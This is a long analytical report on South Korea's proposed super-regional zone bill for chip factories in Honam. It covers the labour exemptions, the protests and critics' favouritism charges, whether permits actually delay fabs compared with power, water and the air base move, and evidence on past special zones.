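The associations and the PPP have an ally in the cabinet on the labour exemptions. On 22 October the PPP lawmaker Cho Ji-yeon asked industry minister Kim Jung-kwan for his ministry's view of the zone bill. He replied that the ministry hoped the law would definitely include the exemptions, 뉴스웨이 reported. In August he said he had heard of a technology company in Chongqing whose staff resisted a six-day week of twelve-hour days because they thought it too short to stay competitive, and ended up working until midnight. The story is very weak evidence about Korean laboratories, but it shows how closely his view of the race matches the employers'.

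The associations and the PPP differ most in what they would do if the exemptions failed. The associations have not asked the Assembly to reject the bill in that case, and most of what they praised on 23 October is either in both versions or needs no new law. They can also pursue the exemptions in talks with the unions and the government, where KEF and the Chamber have seats. Those talks have been slow. They began in September, but the participants did not settle the agenda until 2 November, with working hours second and forms of employment third, according to 프레시안.

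The PPP is not part of those talks. It can argue for the exemptions in the special committee, which it was still refusing to join in late November.

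## Unions, civic groups and small left-wing parties: the law favours large companies

Unions, farmers, civic groups and several small left-wing parties want the DPK to withdraw the zone bill, or at least its labour exemptions. Many of their objections concern working hours, contracts and environmental review. They also complain more generally that the state would give land, money and legal exceptions to a few *chaebol*, South Korea's family-controlled conglomerates, and get little in return.

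### The charge of favouritism

The critics first point to what the public would contribute. In Honam the state would clear an air base, bring in power and water, and add subsidies and tax relief, mostly for companies that are already very profitable. 박 reported that Lee Sang-hyun, co-leader of the Green Party, told a press conference on 10 November that no investor leaves the profits to somebody else. Kim Joon-hyung, who leads the Rebuilding Korea Party in the Assembly, complained that more than 300 exemptions served companies' convenience while far too few provisions protected workers and residents.

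The lawyer Kim Do-hee has called the bill the "notwithstanding law" because so many of its clauses begin by setting aside an existing statute. 가원 argues that many of the rules officials treat as obstacles exist because workers and residents fought for them after deaths and illnesses, including a boy's death from mercury poisoning in 1988. Of the rules covered by the 320 exemptions, those on hazardous chemicals did come out of such fights, but limits on factory floor space mostly did not.

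The most specific charge concerns the bill's clauses on holding companies, which eleven labour and civic groups called a favour "only for SK hynix", according to 장필수. SK hynix is a "grandchild" company of SK Group's holding company, so the looser ownership rule would let it share the cost of a new factory company with outside investors. Samsung Electronics has no holding company above it and doesn't need the change. Other groups could use the rule, so "only" is an exaggeration, but SK hynix has by far the most obvious use for it because it has two fabs to pay for in Honam.

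The charge that the law favours large companies is weaker for the menu of exemptions as a whole, because any company can use an exemption that its zone's plan includes, and many of the exemptions are for robots, self-driving vehicles and biotechnology. The charge is stronger for subsidies and tax relief, because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix pledged half of the total investment and would receive half of any support that was proportional to investment.

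Labour groups also expect the exceptions to spread, and warned that the exemption on hours could weaken workers' protections more broadly, Jung reported. There is some evidence for this. The bill already includes exemptions written for other kinds of zone, and Ko Dong-jin's rival bill would exempt chip researchers everywhere. On 23 October Lee asked officials to consider easing the rules on hours by decree, which would presumably apply outside the zones too. With a zone planned for each region, the exceptions could become the normal rules for new factories in the provinces. Whether that is bad depends on the rule, since any that protect nobody should probably be scrapped everywhere.

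### The coalition and the November protests

The protests began within days of the first bill and had different organisers:

| Date | Event | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Joint press conference by the KCTU and FKTU | Drop the labour exemptions |
| 27 October | Press conference by a coalition of 134 groups | Withdraw the bill |
| 7 November | Rallies by both union federations in Seoul | Drop the labour exemptions |
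| 10 November | Press conference by seven parties and more than 80 groups | Withdraw the bill |
| 13 November | March by non-regular workers, then a sit-in | Scrap the bill and extend labour law to all workers |
| 21 November | March organised by 143 groups | Scrap the bill |
| 25 November | About 80 groups in Honam form an alliance | Withdraw the DPK's bills but build the chip zone |

The parties at the Assembly on 10 November included the Rebuilding Korea Party, the Progressive Party and the Justice Party, and the groups included the KCTU and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. 박's article gives the number of groups as 83 in its subheading and 84 in its text. The figures of 134 and 143 are for the coalition that organised the march. That coalition opposes the three megaprojects as well as the bill. Many of its members are also on the other lists, so adding the totals together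 would count them twice.

At the rallies of 7 November, the union federations also called for a later retirement age and for subcontracted workers' right to bargain with the main company, 서울신문 reported. The turnout is therefore a poor measure of how many people came because of the zones.

The march on 13 November fell on the anniversary of the death of Chun Tae-il, a garment worker who set himself on fire in 1970 to protest against working conditions. Participants walked 4.9 kilometres from the employers' association KEF to the Assembly, where 124 people began a sit-in, according to *전태일 56주기, 거리로 나선 비정규직 "초광역특구법 폐기, 근기법 전면 적용"* (최, 2026). They described the bill as 320 favours to the chaebol.

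The march announced for 21 November went ahead. After a rally of about an hour and 40 minutes outside the Assembly, the crowd walked to the DPK's headquarters and threw large balloons with slogans such as "destruction of rights" at the building. 프레시안 reported this but gave no turnout figure.

Farmers were prominent, because the bill would also lift protections on farmland and irrigation water. But the local speakers in 프레시안's report were fighting projects that are going ahead without the bill. One lives where the Yongin chip complex is due to be built, and another farms near a reservoir that would receive waste water from SK hynix's plant there. A third, from Hongseong in South Chungcheong, opposes a power line meant to carry electricity to the capital region. Their experience is better evidence of how the state treats people near large projects than of what this law would add.

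The march did not persuade the DPK to withdraw its bills.

### Which critics would accept a zone law

가원 rejects the bill in any form, arguing that the real problem is an industrial policy that puts one industry's growth ahead of social rights and residents' power to decide. In this view, deleting or rewriting a few of the 320 exemptions would not fix that problem.

The Honam alliance takes a different position, which may be the most awkward for the DPK because the alliance's members live where the factories would go. It welcomed the chip zone as a chance for the region but said the DPK's bills had turned it into "poisoned food", 한겨레 reported. It rejected Park's bill, Choi's bill and a third DPK bill that Yoon Jun-byeong filed on 30 October. Only Park's has the exemption on hours, but the alliance said all three favoured the chaebol and simplified environmental permits. It also objected that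 Park's would open the way to for-profit hospitals and elite schools.

The FKTU seems closest to accepting a bill without the labour exemptions. In a joint statement on 23 October, the FKTU and the KCTU criticised the clauses on working hours and fixed-term contracts and asked the government to return to negotiation, 권 reported. But the KCTU had already objected to the bill's effects on education, health care and the environment, and it joined the call for full withdrawal on 10 November. Choi's version would therefore meet the federations' joint demands but not all of the KCTU's.

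Cho Kuk, who heads the Rebuilding Korea Party's policy institute, said on 21 October that he fully agreed with the need for a zone in Honam, but he objected to the "dangerous" labour exemptions and the bill's timing. Lee had asked the leaders of both federations in September to seek a solution through talks. Cho said the working group had met five times but had not reached the main issue when the DPK filed its bill, 뉴스토마토 reported.

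Three weeks later Cho's party joined the coalition's press conference, and by 26 November it had its own zone bill, so it evidently wants a different law rather than none. If the PPP filibusters, the DPK will probably need help from smaller parties to end the filibuster, which would give the Rebuilding Korea Party some influence over the final text.

The planned law has critics inside the DPK too. On 28 October the party's lawmaker Lee Yong-woo argued that the labour exemptions breached the principle that working conditions must be set by law, 프레시안 reported.

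### What the critics propose instead

The People's Health Institute has the most developed proposals. It asks for:

- a right for towns, local councils, residents and civic groups to take part in decisions on a zone
- a power for local governments or residents to stop an exemption that lowers labour, environmental or safety standards
- responsibility for the central government if a zone fails, since it holds the powers to designate and evaluate
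- a plan for the places that do not get a zone.

The Assembly could write much of this into the existing bill. The proposals would slow projects somewhat, especially if residents could block an exemption, but the factories could still be built. The last point is also valid, because a law that concentrates help in chosen areas may move growth from Seoul to Gwangju and still leave a poor county elsewhere no better off.

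Other critics want a different kind of regional policy. On 10 November the coalition asked for a policy that starts from residents' rights and needs. 가원 argues that people in the provinces hope for secure jobs, housing, medical care and schools, and that the state should guarantee these directly instead of expecting a company's investment to bring them. At the march on 21 November, Jeong Young-i, president of a national women farmers' association, said that real regional development would let farmers keep farming and young people see a future in the countryside. The non-regular workers want the Labour Standards Act to cover everyone, including the 14 million people they say it now leaves out.

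Better hospitals and schools would help people stay, and the government accepts that workers need both. But in these proposals the critics do not say which employers would provide the secure jobs or what the services would cost. They reply that two decades of trying to attract companies have not stopped the capital region from growing. That is a reason to doubt the government's approach, but it does not show that the critics' proposals would work better.

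### The government's replies

No minister seems to have answered the charge of favouritism point by point. 라 reported that Kim Min-seok defended the plan on 21 October by saying that infrastructure, financial support and bolder regulatory reform would let the provinces lead future industries. In other words, the government sees the companies as a means of helping the regions. The critics dispute this, so repeating the aim does not answer them.

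Officials have been more conciliatory on labour. The labour ministry said it wanted to balance competitiveness with a healthy working environment, and the DPK's second version of the bill makes a real concession to the unions.

The government could make a better argument based on taxes. Its planned "future response fund" would share some of the tax revenue from chips with people who do not work for Samsung Electronics. But the zone bill would cut taxes for companies in the zones, so the public's share depends on how large those cuts are. The government has not published an estimate. According to the institute, eighteen regional civic groups have filed a freedom of information request for details of how the megaprojects were prepared and reviewed.

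### Does the support come with conditions?

A subsidy for a rich company can be a good deal if the state gets something definite in return. The terms below come from the government's October briefing and the institute's account of the bill's articles, except the last row, which is based on a complaint by Incheon civic groups that 서울신문 reported.

| Condition | In the zone bill? |
|---|---|
| Liability insurance and measures against risks | Yes |
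| Possible loss of a zone's designation after serious harm | Yes |
| Safeguard against property speculation | Yes |
| Hiring local people | None mentioned |
| Repayment if a company drops its investment | None mentioned |
| Sharing profits with the state or region | None mentioned |
| Cutting emissions or saving power | None, according to the civic groups |

The known conditions guard against damage and abuse, but none guarantees the public a return. The bill may have further terms that neither account mentions, and the government could add some in the enforcement decree or when it awards the subsidies. Still, jobs and shared gains are central to the government's case for the law, so officials would probably advertise such terms if they existed.

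The lack of a repayment rule is the least worrying gap, because South Korea's general law on state subsidies lets a ministry attach conditions to a grant and recover the money if the recipient breaks them. But the ministry cannot use that law to recover the value of a faster permit or permission to build higher.

Local hiring matters more because the bill provides homes for employees, which suggests that the government expects many workers to move in from elsewhere. The June tax plan would have rewarded companies for hiring, apparently regardless of where the new staff came from. 박 reported that employers have promised only to "try" to invest and hire more in the provinces. Local suppliers could also miss out. 장필수 says problems arose in Kumamoto, which Lee admires for how quickly its chip factory was built, because local firms did not become part of the chip industry.

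Profit sharing would be the hardest condition to negotiate, but the United States set a precedent in 2023. Its CHIPS Act rules required companies receiving more than $150 million in direct funding to share part of any returns far above their forecasts. Samsung was among the applicants.

The South Korean government already plans to set conditions for data centres, including the efficiency standard and benefit sharing with local people. The DPK could add similar conditions to the zone bill without removing any of the 320 exemptions. That would address much of the Honam alliance's complaint about favouritism, but not its objections to the environmental clauses. It also would not satisfy those who reject the megaprojects altogether.

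## Are permits what holds these projects back?

A chip factory cannot run until it has official approval, land, water, electricity and a company ready to pay for it, so the slowest of these determines when it can open. The government and the employers both assume that the slowest is official approval. But at Yongin, approval of the industrial park took about a third of the six years between SK hynix's announcement and the start of building. In Honam, the air base and the utilities will probably take longer than official approval.

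### The fast track for chip industrial parks

The developer of a Korean industrial park normally gets a plan approved, then compensates the landowners, then completes the design. The government's fast track would run these steps at the same time, to cut the process from more than ten years to under five. Land minister Kim Yun-duk, who announced the fast track on 29 June, also promised developers advance advice on permits and environmental review, according to 김 (2026), in *[메가프로젝] 공장·주거·R&D 하나로…규제 완화한 '기업형 첨단도시' 짓는다*.

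The fast track depends on an amendment to the Industrial Sites Act, which lawmakers filed on 30 July (박, 2026, *반도체 공장 인허가·보상·설계 동시에…13개 규제 개선 추진*). It was still before the National Assembly on 23 October, and there has been no sign of a vote since.

The figure of "more than ten years" is the usual time for industrial parks in general, so it is a poor baseline for chip parks. Samsung Electronics' park at Yongin was announced in March 2023 and was due for completion in 2031, according to the schedule in Asia Business Daily's *LH "Yongin Advanced System Semiconductor Complex Construction Starts in 2026"*. Compared with that eight-year schedule, finishing a park in five years would save about three.

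On 9 November the government also proposed extending simplified permits to public industrial parks of 10 to 20 million square metres. This could save up to two years, according to 이데일리's *반도체 산단 인허가 최대 2년 단축 추진…대형 공공산단 규제 푼다* (2026). But the Gwangju site covers 8.2 million square metres and Samsung's Yongin park 7.3 million, so both can presumably use the simplified permits already. The change would help Gwangju only if the government added a lot of neighbouring land to the site.

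### Six years at Yongin

SK hynix announced its Yongin site in February 2019. The original goal was to start preparing the land by 2021 and make chips in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yongin SK Semiconductor Complex to Begin Construction Next Month*. The company now expects to open its first clean room, the dust-free hall where it makes the chips, in February 2027. The main steps were these:

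- **April 2019.** The developer applied for approval of the industrial park.
- **March 2021.** Yongin City approved the park.
- **November 2022.** SK hynix settled a dispute over water with the neighbouring city of Yeoju.
- **February 2023.** The developer had paid 99 percent of the compensation for land, but surveys for buried antiquities were still going on, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Semiconductor Cluster Breaks Ground for the First Time*.
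- **July 2024.** SK hynix committed 9.4 trillion won to the first fab.
- **February 2025.** The city granted the building permit, and the company broke ground.

These dates divide the 72 months between the announcement and the groundbreaking only roughly, because some of the work overlapped.

| Period | Months | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2019 | 2 | Preparing the application |
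| April 2019 to March 2021 | 23 | Approval of the industrial park |
| March 2021 to November 2022 | 20 | Land purchase and the water dispute |
| November 2022 to February 2025 | 27 | Remaining land, site works and the company's decision to invest |

The dispute with Yeoju shows how hard it can be to separate permits from other causes of delay. SK hynix wanted to lay underground pipes through the city, and the mayor refused permission without more compensation, according to K-ERC's *SK hynix's W122tr chip cluster project hits snag over water dispute*. The permit was missing because the mayor was bargaining, and a shorter deadline would not have changed what Yeoju wanted. A law that let national approval replace the city's consent would have ended the dispute by taking away Yeoju's bargaining power.

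SK hynix's own plans also explain some of the time the project has taken. In 2019 the company intended to start investing only after 2022, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix-led $101 bn Korean chip project delayed again*, so faster approval might have left it with an empty site. Then memory prices slumped, and the company cut its investment for 2023 by about half. In February 2026, after demand had recovered, it brought forward the opening of the first clean room by three months, according to Argus Media's *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026).

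The building permit itself seems to have caused little delay. SK hynix broke ground within about a week of receiving it, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix breaks ground on its 1st fab in Yongin semiconductor cluster* (2025). The company started on 24 February 2025, ahead of the expected March start.

Samsung's nearby park got through the approval procedure faster, but its power supply has taken longer to arrange. The land ministry approved the park in December 2024, 21 months after it was announced. The state power company, Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), has so far agreed to supply only 6 of the 9 gigawatts (GW) the park will need. It hopes to sign for the rest in 2027, according to *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료* (황, 2026).

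In July 2026 the land minister promised to finish Samsung's park up to seven years earlier than planned, according to 이데일리's *국토장관 "호남 반도체산단 획기적 단축…1개월 내 후보지 지정* (2026). Under the government's roadmap a month later, Yongin as a whole would still not receive its full 14.7 GW until 2041. That date may not delay the project, because the last fabs will not need power until they are built. But if Samsung builds years earlier, it will also need the power earlier.

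### Why Kumamoto was faster

Lee's model for speed is TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto. TSMC announced the plant in November 2021, started construction in April 2022, opened the building in February 2024 and began mass production that December.

TSMC took 22 months from groundbreaking to opening the building, only slightly less than the 24 months SK hynix expects to take from groundbreaking to its first clean room. Nearly all the difference between the projects came before groundbreaking. TSMC broke ground five months after its announcement, while SK hynix took six years.

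Japanese officials did help, but TSMC also had a much easier site. It built one factory on about 20 hectares beside an existing Sony chip plant, in an area with plentiful groundwater. SK hynix's park covers more than 400 hectares that the developer had to buy from landowners, and it needs water from another city. TSMC's second Kumamoto plant started later than planned, and in 2025 the company's chairman blamed traffic congestion around the site, which fast permits did not relieve.

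Projects have started quickly in South Korea too. On 12 November 2026, Samsung companies broke ground on three projects in Chungcheong, a little over four months after announcing their plans for the region on 2 July. Lee attended the ceremony on Samsung Electronics' Onyang campus in Asan. Samsung may have been preparing the projects for much longer, and officials processed the paperwork quickly. Still, the projects started without the zone bill or the amendment, which suggests that existing law allows a quick start where a company already has a suitable site.

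### Moving the Gwangju air base

Honam has no such site yet, but the air base has advantages. The state owns the land, which makes it easier to acquire (이 and 김, 2026, *'250만평 국유지' 광주 군공항 반도체 산단…부지 확보 강점, 전력·용수 난제*). The land is also already flat, and Lee's chief of staff said the companies considered it the best site in the region. But the fast track's plan to compensate landowners earlier would save little time on the airfield itself, because the state owns it.

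The air force has to leave its Gwangju base before the chip project can use the site. The move planned for mid-2028 would spread the base's functions among other bases, such as those at Yecheon, Seosan and Chungju. The first chips from Gwangju are due in June 2030 and a permanent replacement base in Muan at the end of 2032, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK 호남 반도체…광주 군공항 '이전비용·한미협의·작전공백' 변수*. The aircraft would therefore spend more than four years at temporary bases, or longer if Muan, which has resisted taking the base, delays the replacement.

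Speakers at a forum in the Assembly on 15 September doubted that the move could happen so quickly. Kim Jae-beom of Yonsei University asked who would take responsibility for national security if the compressed schedule went wrong. Lim Cheol-gyun of the Korea Research Institute for Strategy thought the government should check whether other bases could do what Gwangju does now before setting a year for the move.

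The United States also has a say, because its forces share the base. Yun Young-dae, who advises the city of Daegu on moving military facilities, said about 1.7 million square metres, a fifth of the site, is for American or joint use. South Korea would have to negotiate the return of this land, then test and clean the soil. Yun said cleaning up former American bases around Uijeongbu and Dongducheon took at least four to five years. If the clean-up at Gwangju began in late 2028 and took four years, that part of the site would not be ready until late 2032.

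A senior presidential official said that repeated working meetings could not bring the Gwangju military airport's move any earlier than 2028 (박, 2026, *삼성·SK 사장들, 빨리 추진돼 놀랐다"…靑, 광주 군공항 2028년 이전*). Nothing in the zone bill would make the air force or the American military move sooner. The government instead intends to handle planning, permits and ground surveys while the base is still operating. It also wants to start levelling land that the air force had set aside for an ammunition depot but does not use. If that land is big enough for a fab, work on the first factory could start before the runway closes.

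### Power and water for four fabs

The official requirements and dates for Honam are these:

| What the site needs | Quantity | Official date |
|---|---|---|
| Power, phase one | About 3 GW, with one line and one substation | End of 2028 or 2029 |
| Power, phase two | About 3 GW more, with another line and substation | None yet |
| Water | 650,000 tonnes a day | 2030 |

Phase one was due to supply power from the end of 2028 under the August roadmap, but in 2029 under the agreement that KEPCO, the chip makers, and local and national government signed two days later. Total demand is about 6.3 GW, or nearly 1.6 GW for each of the four fabs if they use equal amounts, so phase one could power almost two fabs.

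KEPCO told lawmakers in October that the site would need at least two 345-kilovolt lines and two substations, according to 이 (2026), in *호남 반도체 산단 6GW 전력공급 협약 연내 추진…용인 9GW는 내년*. KEPCO aims to sign the phase two agreement by the end of 2026. But as 황 pointed out, signing an agreement does not determine when KEPCO will finish the lines, which depends on permits and on how quickly the companies build.

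Power lines can take years because they cross other people's land. Residents along the long-distance routes planned for Yongin have strongly opposed them. Building in Honam should be easier, since the first line there would branch off an existing one between Sinjangseong and Singwangju. For phase two, KEPCO is expected to look first at land along national roads and rivers, presumably to avoid disputes with landowners.

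Money could also hold up the lines. KEPCO expects to pay less than 20 percent of the 1.4 trillion won cost of phase one, with the chip makers paying the rest, according to 황 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 한전 사장 "호남 반도체 클러스터 전력망 비용 20% 미만 부담*. The chip act passed in January lets the state and local governments cover 50 to 100 percent of such costs, but the government has not decided how much it will pay. KEPCO has little room left to borrow and has asked Samsung and SK hynix to pay 25 trillion won of electricity bills in advance.

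Lines help only if there is enough electricity to send through them. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast demand of 19.1 GW and supply of 16.8 GW in 2030, according to 박 (2026), in *서남권 반도체 팹, 정상가동 위해 '원전 2기' 전력 필요*. It concluded that the southwestern cluster would need about two nuclear reactors' worth of extra power to run normally.

At a forum hosted by the PPP lawmaker Ko Dong-jin in July, Jeong Yong-hoon, a nuclear engineer at the university KAIST, gave a much larger estimate. He said the Yongin and Honam fabs and the country's AI data centres would together need 39.7 GW, or 348 terawatt-hours a year. 박 (2026) reported in *반도체·AI에 발전량 58% 더 필요"…전문가들 "전력대책 시급* that this is 58 percent of what South Korea generated in 2025. The estimate is probably too high because it is based on every site running at full power all year. At 80 percent of full power, the total would be about 278 terawatt-hours.

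Jeong makes a stronger point about timing. He said a reactor started now would be finished between 2032 and 2035, and that a shortage of turbines limits how fast anyone can add gas-fired plants. Renewable power is quicker to build, but it needs storage and transmission lines before it can supply a factory that runs day and night.

The water plan is less advanced. In June the climate ministry divided the 650,000 tonnes among the region's dams, according to *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?* (김, 2026). Dongbok would supply 300,000 tonnes, Juam and Jangheung together 150,000 from their spare capacity, and Boseonggang and Naju 100,000 each. Some of this would require enlarging dams or diverting water from other uses, and in August the government added recycled sewage to the plan. Dongbok also supplies drinking water to Gwangju, which came close to rationing in early 2023.

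At Yongin, the combined water project for both companies took about two years to go from announcement to design. The same delay in Honam would put the start of design in mid-2028, leaving little time to lay pipes before 2030. 김 expected several years of argument there over pipeline routes and compensation for landowners.

### When halving permit time changes nothing

The numbers in this example are invented, except the 24 months for building the factory, which match SK hynix's schedule at Yongin. Suppose a factory needs 18 months for permits, 12 for site works and 24 for construction, one after another, so it would be ready after 54 months. Its water arrives after 48 months. Its power line needs 20 months for permits and then 40 for construction, so electricity arrives after 60 months.

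| Change | Factory ready | Water | Power | Factory can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 48 | 60 | Month 60 |
| Halve the factory's permits | 45 | 48 | 60 | Month 60 |
| Halve the line's permits | 54 | 48 | 50 | Month 54 |
| Halve both | 45 | 48 | 50 | Month 50 |

Halving only the factory's permits saves nine months of paperwork, but the factory still opens on the same day because it has to wait for the line. Halving only the line's permits makes the line ready ten months sooner, but the factory opens only six months sooner because it is not ready until then. Halving both brings the opening forward by the full ten months.

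The permits for a power line can therefore matter more than those for the factory it supplies. This supports the part of the zone bill that would combine infrastructure permits. For the same reason, officials cannot add up the time each reform saves and promise the total.

### How much time the law could save

The Yongin dates give a rough estimate of how much time the reforms could save. Approval of SK hynix's park took 23 months, and land and water took another 20. If the developer had done both at once, as the Industrial Sites Act amendment intends, they would have taken 23 months instead of 43. If the zone bill had also halved the approval time, land and water would still have taken 20 months, so the bill would have saved only three more.

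By this estimate, the two laws together might have saved almost two of the six years, nearly all of it through the amendment. The zone bill would have saved more time if it had also let the state overrule Yeoju. Both laws would have saved less if SK hynix had kept to its plan not to invest before 2022.

In Honam, faster permits cannot bring forward work on the airfield while the air force is there, but they could help on the depot land. The government named the base as a candidate for a national industrial park in July 2026. At the pace of Samsung's Yongin park, approval would take 21 months, until April 2028. If construction of a fab started then and took 24 months, the fab would be ready in April 2030, shortly before the June target.

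The zone bill would come late in that process. If the government designated a Honam zone in June 2027, about ten months of the approval would remain, and halving that time would save five months. This could help if the schedule slips elsewhere, but only if the fab's power and water are also ready early. The bill could save more time on the phase two power line and later fabs, which have more of their permitting left. There is no public breakdown of how long the line's permits would take, so it is hard to say how much more.

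Some procedures slow chip makers down, but the government is changing several of them outside the zone bill. Companies in large industrial parks now have to amend their original permit every time they expand. In August the government promised to let them get a separate permit for each new building instead. It also planned to cut the wait for a gas safety inspection from seven days to three. Chip fabs add gas equipment about 1,800 times a year, so even short waits can delay a lot of equipment. Officials also sought to exempt the first Honam power line from the feasibility study that large public projects normally undergo.

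A law cannot decide when the companies invest. Samsung and SK hynix have not announced when they will start building in Honam, and a presidential official said in August that they would start once the land was secured. A person in the chip industry told 권 that the companies could not settle the timing and size of their investment until the plans for power and water were more concrete.

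## Do special zones draw companies and workers away from the capital?

Even if the land, power and water are ready on time, companies and their engineers must still be willing to leave the capital region. The zone bill relies on special terms to persuade them. South Korea has tried similar policies for decades, mostly with weaker incentives, and the results have been mixed.

How much the country gains from a zone's growth depends on where the investment would otherwise have gone. A company may build a factory in the zone that it would otherwise have built abroad. It may choose the zone over a site near Seoul, which adds little to national output but is the aim of Lee's regional policy. If it moves from the next county, one provincial town gains at another's expense. Official investment totals combine all these cases, along with factories that companies would have built on the same site anyway.

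Most studies estimate a zone's effect by comparing its growth with that of similar places without one. If employment rises by 12 percent in the zone and 9 percent in the other places, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the zone. That is doubtful when governments choose places because they look promising or because they are in trouble.

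| Zone type | Start | Main incentives | Evidence of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development zones | 1973 (Daedeok), zone policy from 2005 | Tax relief, help in commercialising research | Comparisons within one region |
| Free economic zones | 2003 | Lower taxes and customs duties, looser rules, sites | Higher sales in two of seven zones |
| Special local development zones | 2004 | Exemptions from national rules | No significant effect |
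| Regulation-free zones | 2019 | Trials of new technology | No clear measurement |
| Opportunity development zones | 2024 | Tax relief, finance, exemptions | Company plans and official totals |

### Free economic zones

Free economic zones exist mainly to attract foreign investors. The first was Incheon in August 2003, and Busan-Jinhae and Gwangyang Bay followed in October. By the end of 2021 the zones had attracted $20.5 billion in foreign investment, according to Daum's *FDI in Korea's free economic zones hit 3-year high of $1.3 bn*. The $1.3 billion that investors pledged in 2021 was less than 5 percent of the national total.

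Kim and Lee (2025) carried out the most thorough test of the zones in *Free Economic Zones and Firm Performance*, published by the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank. They used the accounts of 54,623 companies from 1998 to 2020, covering seven zones and the rest of the country. After designation, sales by companies in the zones rose 19 percent relative to companies elsewhere. Labour productivity rose 20 percent and exports 9 percent, but they found no significant effect on profits.

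Much of the gain in sales seems to have come from companies in the zones catching up with the others, since they started out behind. Kim and Lee estimate the overall impact after designation at only about 4 percent.

They also compared companies in the zones with others in the same county. This accounts for some of the differences between regions but can exaggerate the effect. If a company in a zone takes 10 billion won of orders from a neighbour outside it, total sales do not change, but the gap between the two companies grows by 20 billion won. The nationwide comparison is less affected because few of its companies are near a zone. It produced the same 19 percent, so business taken from neighbours probably explains little of the result. Neither comparison tests whether companies moved from Seoul.

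The results by region are less encouraging for Honam. Sales rose significantly only in Busan-Jinhae (20 percent) and Incheon (22 percent), and Incheon is in the capital region, which the zone bill is meant to relieve.

Kim and Lee think zones need time to produce gains, often more than a decade. The zones designated in 2003 gained 30 percent in sales as a group, while those designated in 2008 and 2013 showed no significant gain. But Gwangyang Bay, which is in Honam, was designated in the same month as Busan-Jinhae, so time cannot explain why only Busan-Jinhae had a clear gain. Busan-Jinhae had a much bigger city and port to build on, which may have mattered more. The evidence that zones need time is also uncertain, because the results were statistically weak when Kim and Lee used a method designed for zones with different start dates.

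In a 2011 survey, Kim Bo-hyun and Lee Dong-geun asked foreign companies already in the zones what mattered to them. The most important factors were prepared land and reduced rents, skilled workers, competent officials and good living conditions. The survey did not include companies that had considered a zone and gone elsewhere, whose answers might have been more useful.

### Zones that mainly relax rules

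The closest precedent for the zone bill's list of exemptions is the special local development zone, which gives a locality relief from selected national rules but little money. Kim et al. compared 30 localities that received zones in 2005 with 32 that received them only after 2015. The comparison is sensible because both groups wanted a zone and eventually got one. The early zones had no significant effect on population, regional output, the employment rate or the rate at which residents moved away.

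In an older study of 32 zones, *An Empirical Study on Regional Economic Effects of the Special Local Development Zone*, 허재완 and 정보리 called the economic effects "very disappointing" except in a few regions.

Many of these zones promote local food or tourism, so their failure to raise output is weak evidence about zones for chip factories. They may also have had effects too small to detect with about 60 localities. Still, the studies give provinces reason to doubt that a list of exemptions will attract companies by itself. Honam's super-regional zone would come with four chip factories, but other regions might get the exemptions without a comparable investor.

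Regulation-free zones are harder to judge, because a company can finish its trial and leave. No study seems to have measured how many companies stayed and built factories.

The state began building the Daedeok science park, in the central city of Daejeon, in 1973 and introduced a formal policy on research and development zones in 2005. Yang and Jun's *Quasi-Experimental Design of the Impact of R&D Zone Policy on Regional Economic Growth* examined Daedeok's effect using data for 2002 to 2010 from 33 localities in Daejeon and the two Chungcheong provinces. The data exclude Seoul, so the study cannot distinguish companies that left the capital from those that started locally. Daedeok would also be difficult to copy, because state research institutes had operated there for three decades before the tax relief began.

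The government argues that earlier programmes failed partly because ministries ran them separately. *Policy Integration for the Five Growth Poles and Three Special Zones (5G3S)* (Lee, Ryu and Kim, 2026) provides some support for this. This case study of opportunity and education zones in Chungcheong found that the two programmes had compatible goals but that their policy tools only partly complemented each other. That is a reason to coordinate the programmes, though a case study cannot show how much coordination would increase investment.

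### Opportunity development zones

Like the zone bill, opportunity development zones are meant to bring large private investments to the provinces. They offer tax and financial support, regulatory exceptions and better living conditions, according to Invest Korea's *Opportunity Development Zones* (2025), a government guide for investors. A new business site can get a full exemption from corporate income tax for five years and a 50% cut for two more.

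The government designated the first of these zones in June 2024. By November, the first two rounds of designations covered all 14 provinces and large cities outside the capital region, with planned investments of 74 trillion won, according to Smart City Korea's *기회발전특구 2차 지정6개 시·도에 33조 8000억 원 투자* (2024). In February 2026, the government said investments of about 33 trillion won were under way, according to Asia Business Daily's *Additional Opportunity Development Special Zones in Busan and Ulsan*.

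If the two totals measure the same thing, less than half of the planned investment had started by then. That would be reasonable progress after 20 months, since large factories take years to build. But neither total measures how much investment the zones caused. Local governments choose the sites together with companies that intend to invest, so a zone can follow a decision a company has already made. There seems to be no public audit that separates such investment from investment the incentives attracted. The super-regional zones could have the same problem, since companies could propose those too.

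The law also allows opportunity zones in parts of the capital region that are losing people or lie near the North Korean border. In northern Gyeonggi, seven of the ten cities and counties fall into one of these groups, but none had been able to apply by November 2026, according to 이데일리's *10개 시·군중 7곳 인구감소·접경지역…경기북부 기회발전특구 언제쯤* (2026). Local officials consider this unfair, but keeping the best incentives out of commuting distance is useful for a policy meant to draw companies away from Seoul.

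### What studies abroad have found

*Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and Van Reenen, 2019) studied British grants for companies that invested in poorer areas. The researchers used changes in European Union rules that altered which areas qualified for reasons unrelated to how their economies had recently been doing. This avoided a misleading comparison, since struggling areas were more likely to qualify. Raising the maximum grant by 10 percentage points of the investment increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10 percent. The researchers found no sign of matching job losses in nearby areas that did not qualify.

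The whole gain came from small firms. Large companies took the grants without expanding.

Einiö and Overman (2020), in *The Effect of Supporting Local Business*, found a less favourable result for an English programme that helped businesses in 30 deprived areas. They compared places just inside the boundary with places just outside it, then examined places further away. Employment rose inside the boundary and fell outside it. The difference faded with distance and did not last after the programme ended, as we would expect if businesses moved a short distance to collect the benefit.

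Neither programme involved anything as large as a chip factory. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) compares American counties that won very large plants with the runners-up, which the companies had also considered suitable. Five years after the plants opened, existing factories in the winning counties were about 12 percent more productive than those in the losing counties. The gains were larger in industries that shared workers and technology with the new plant.

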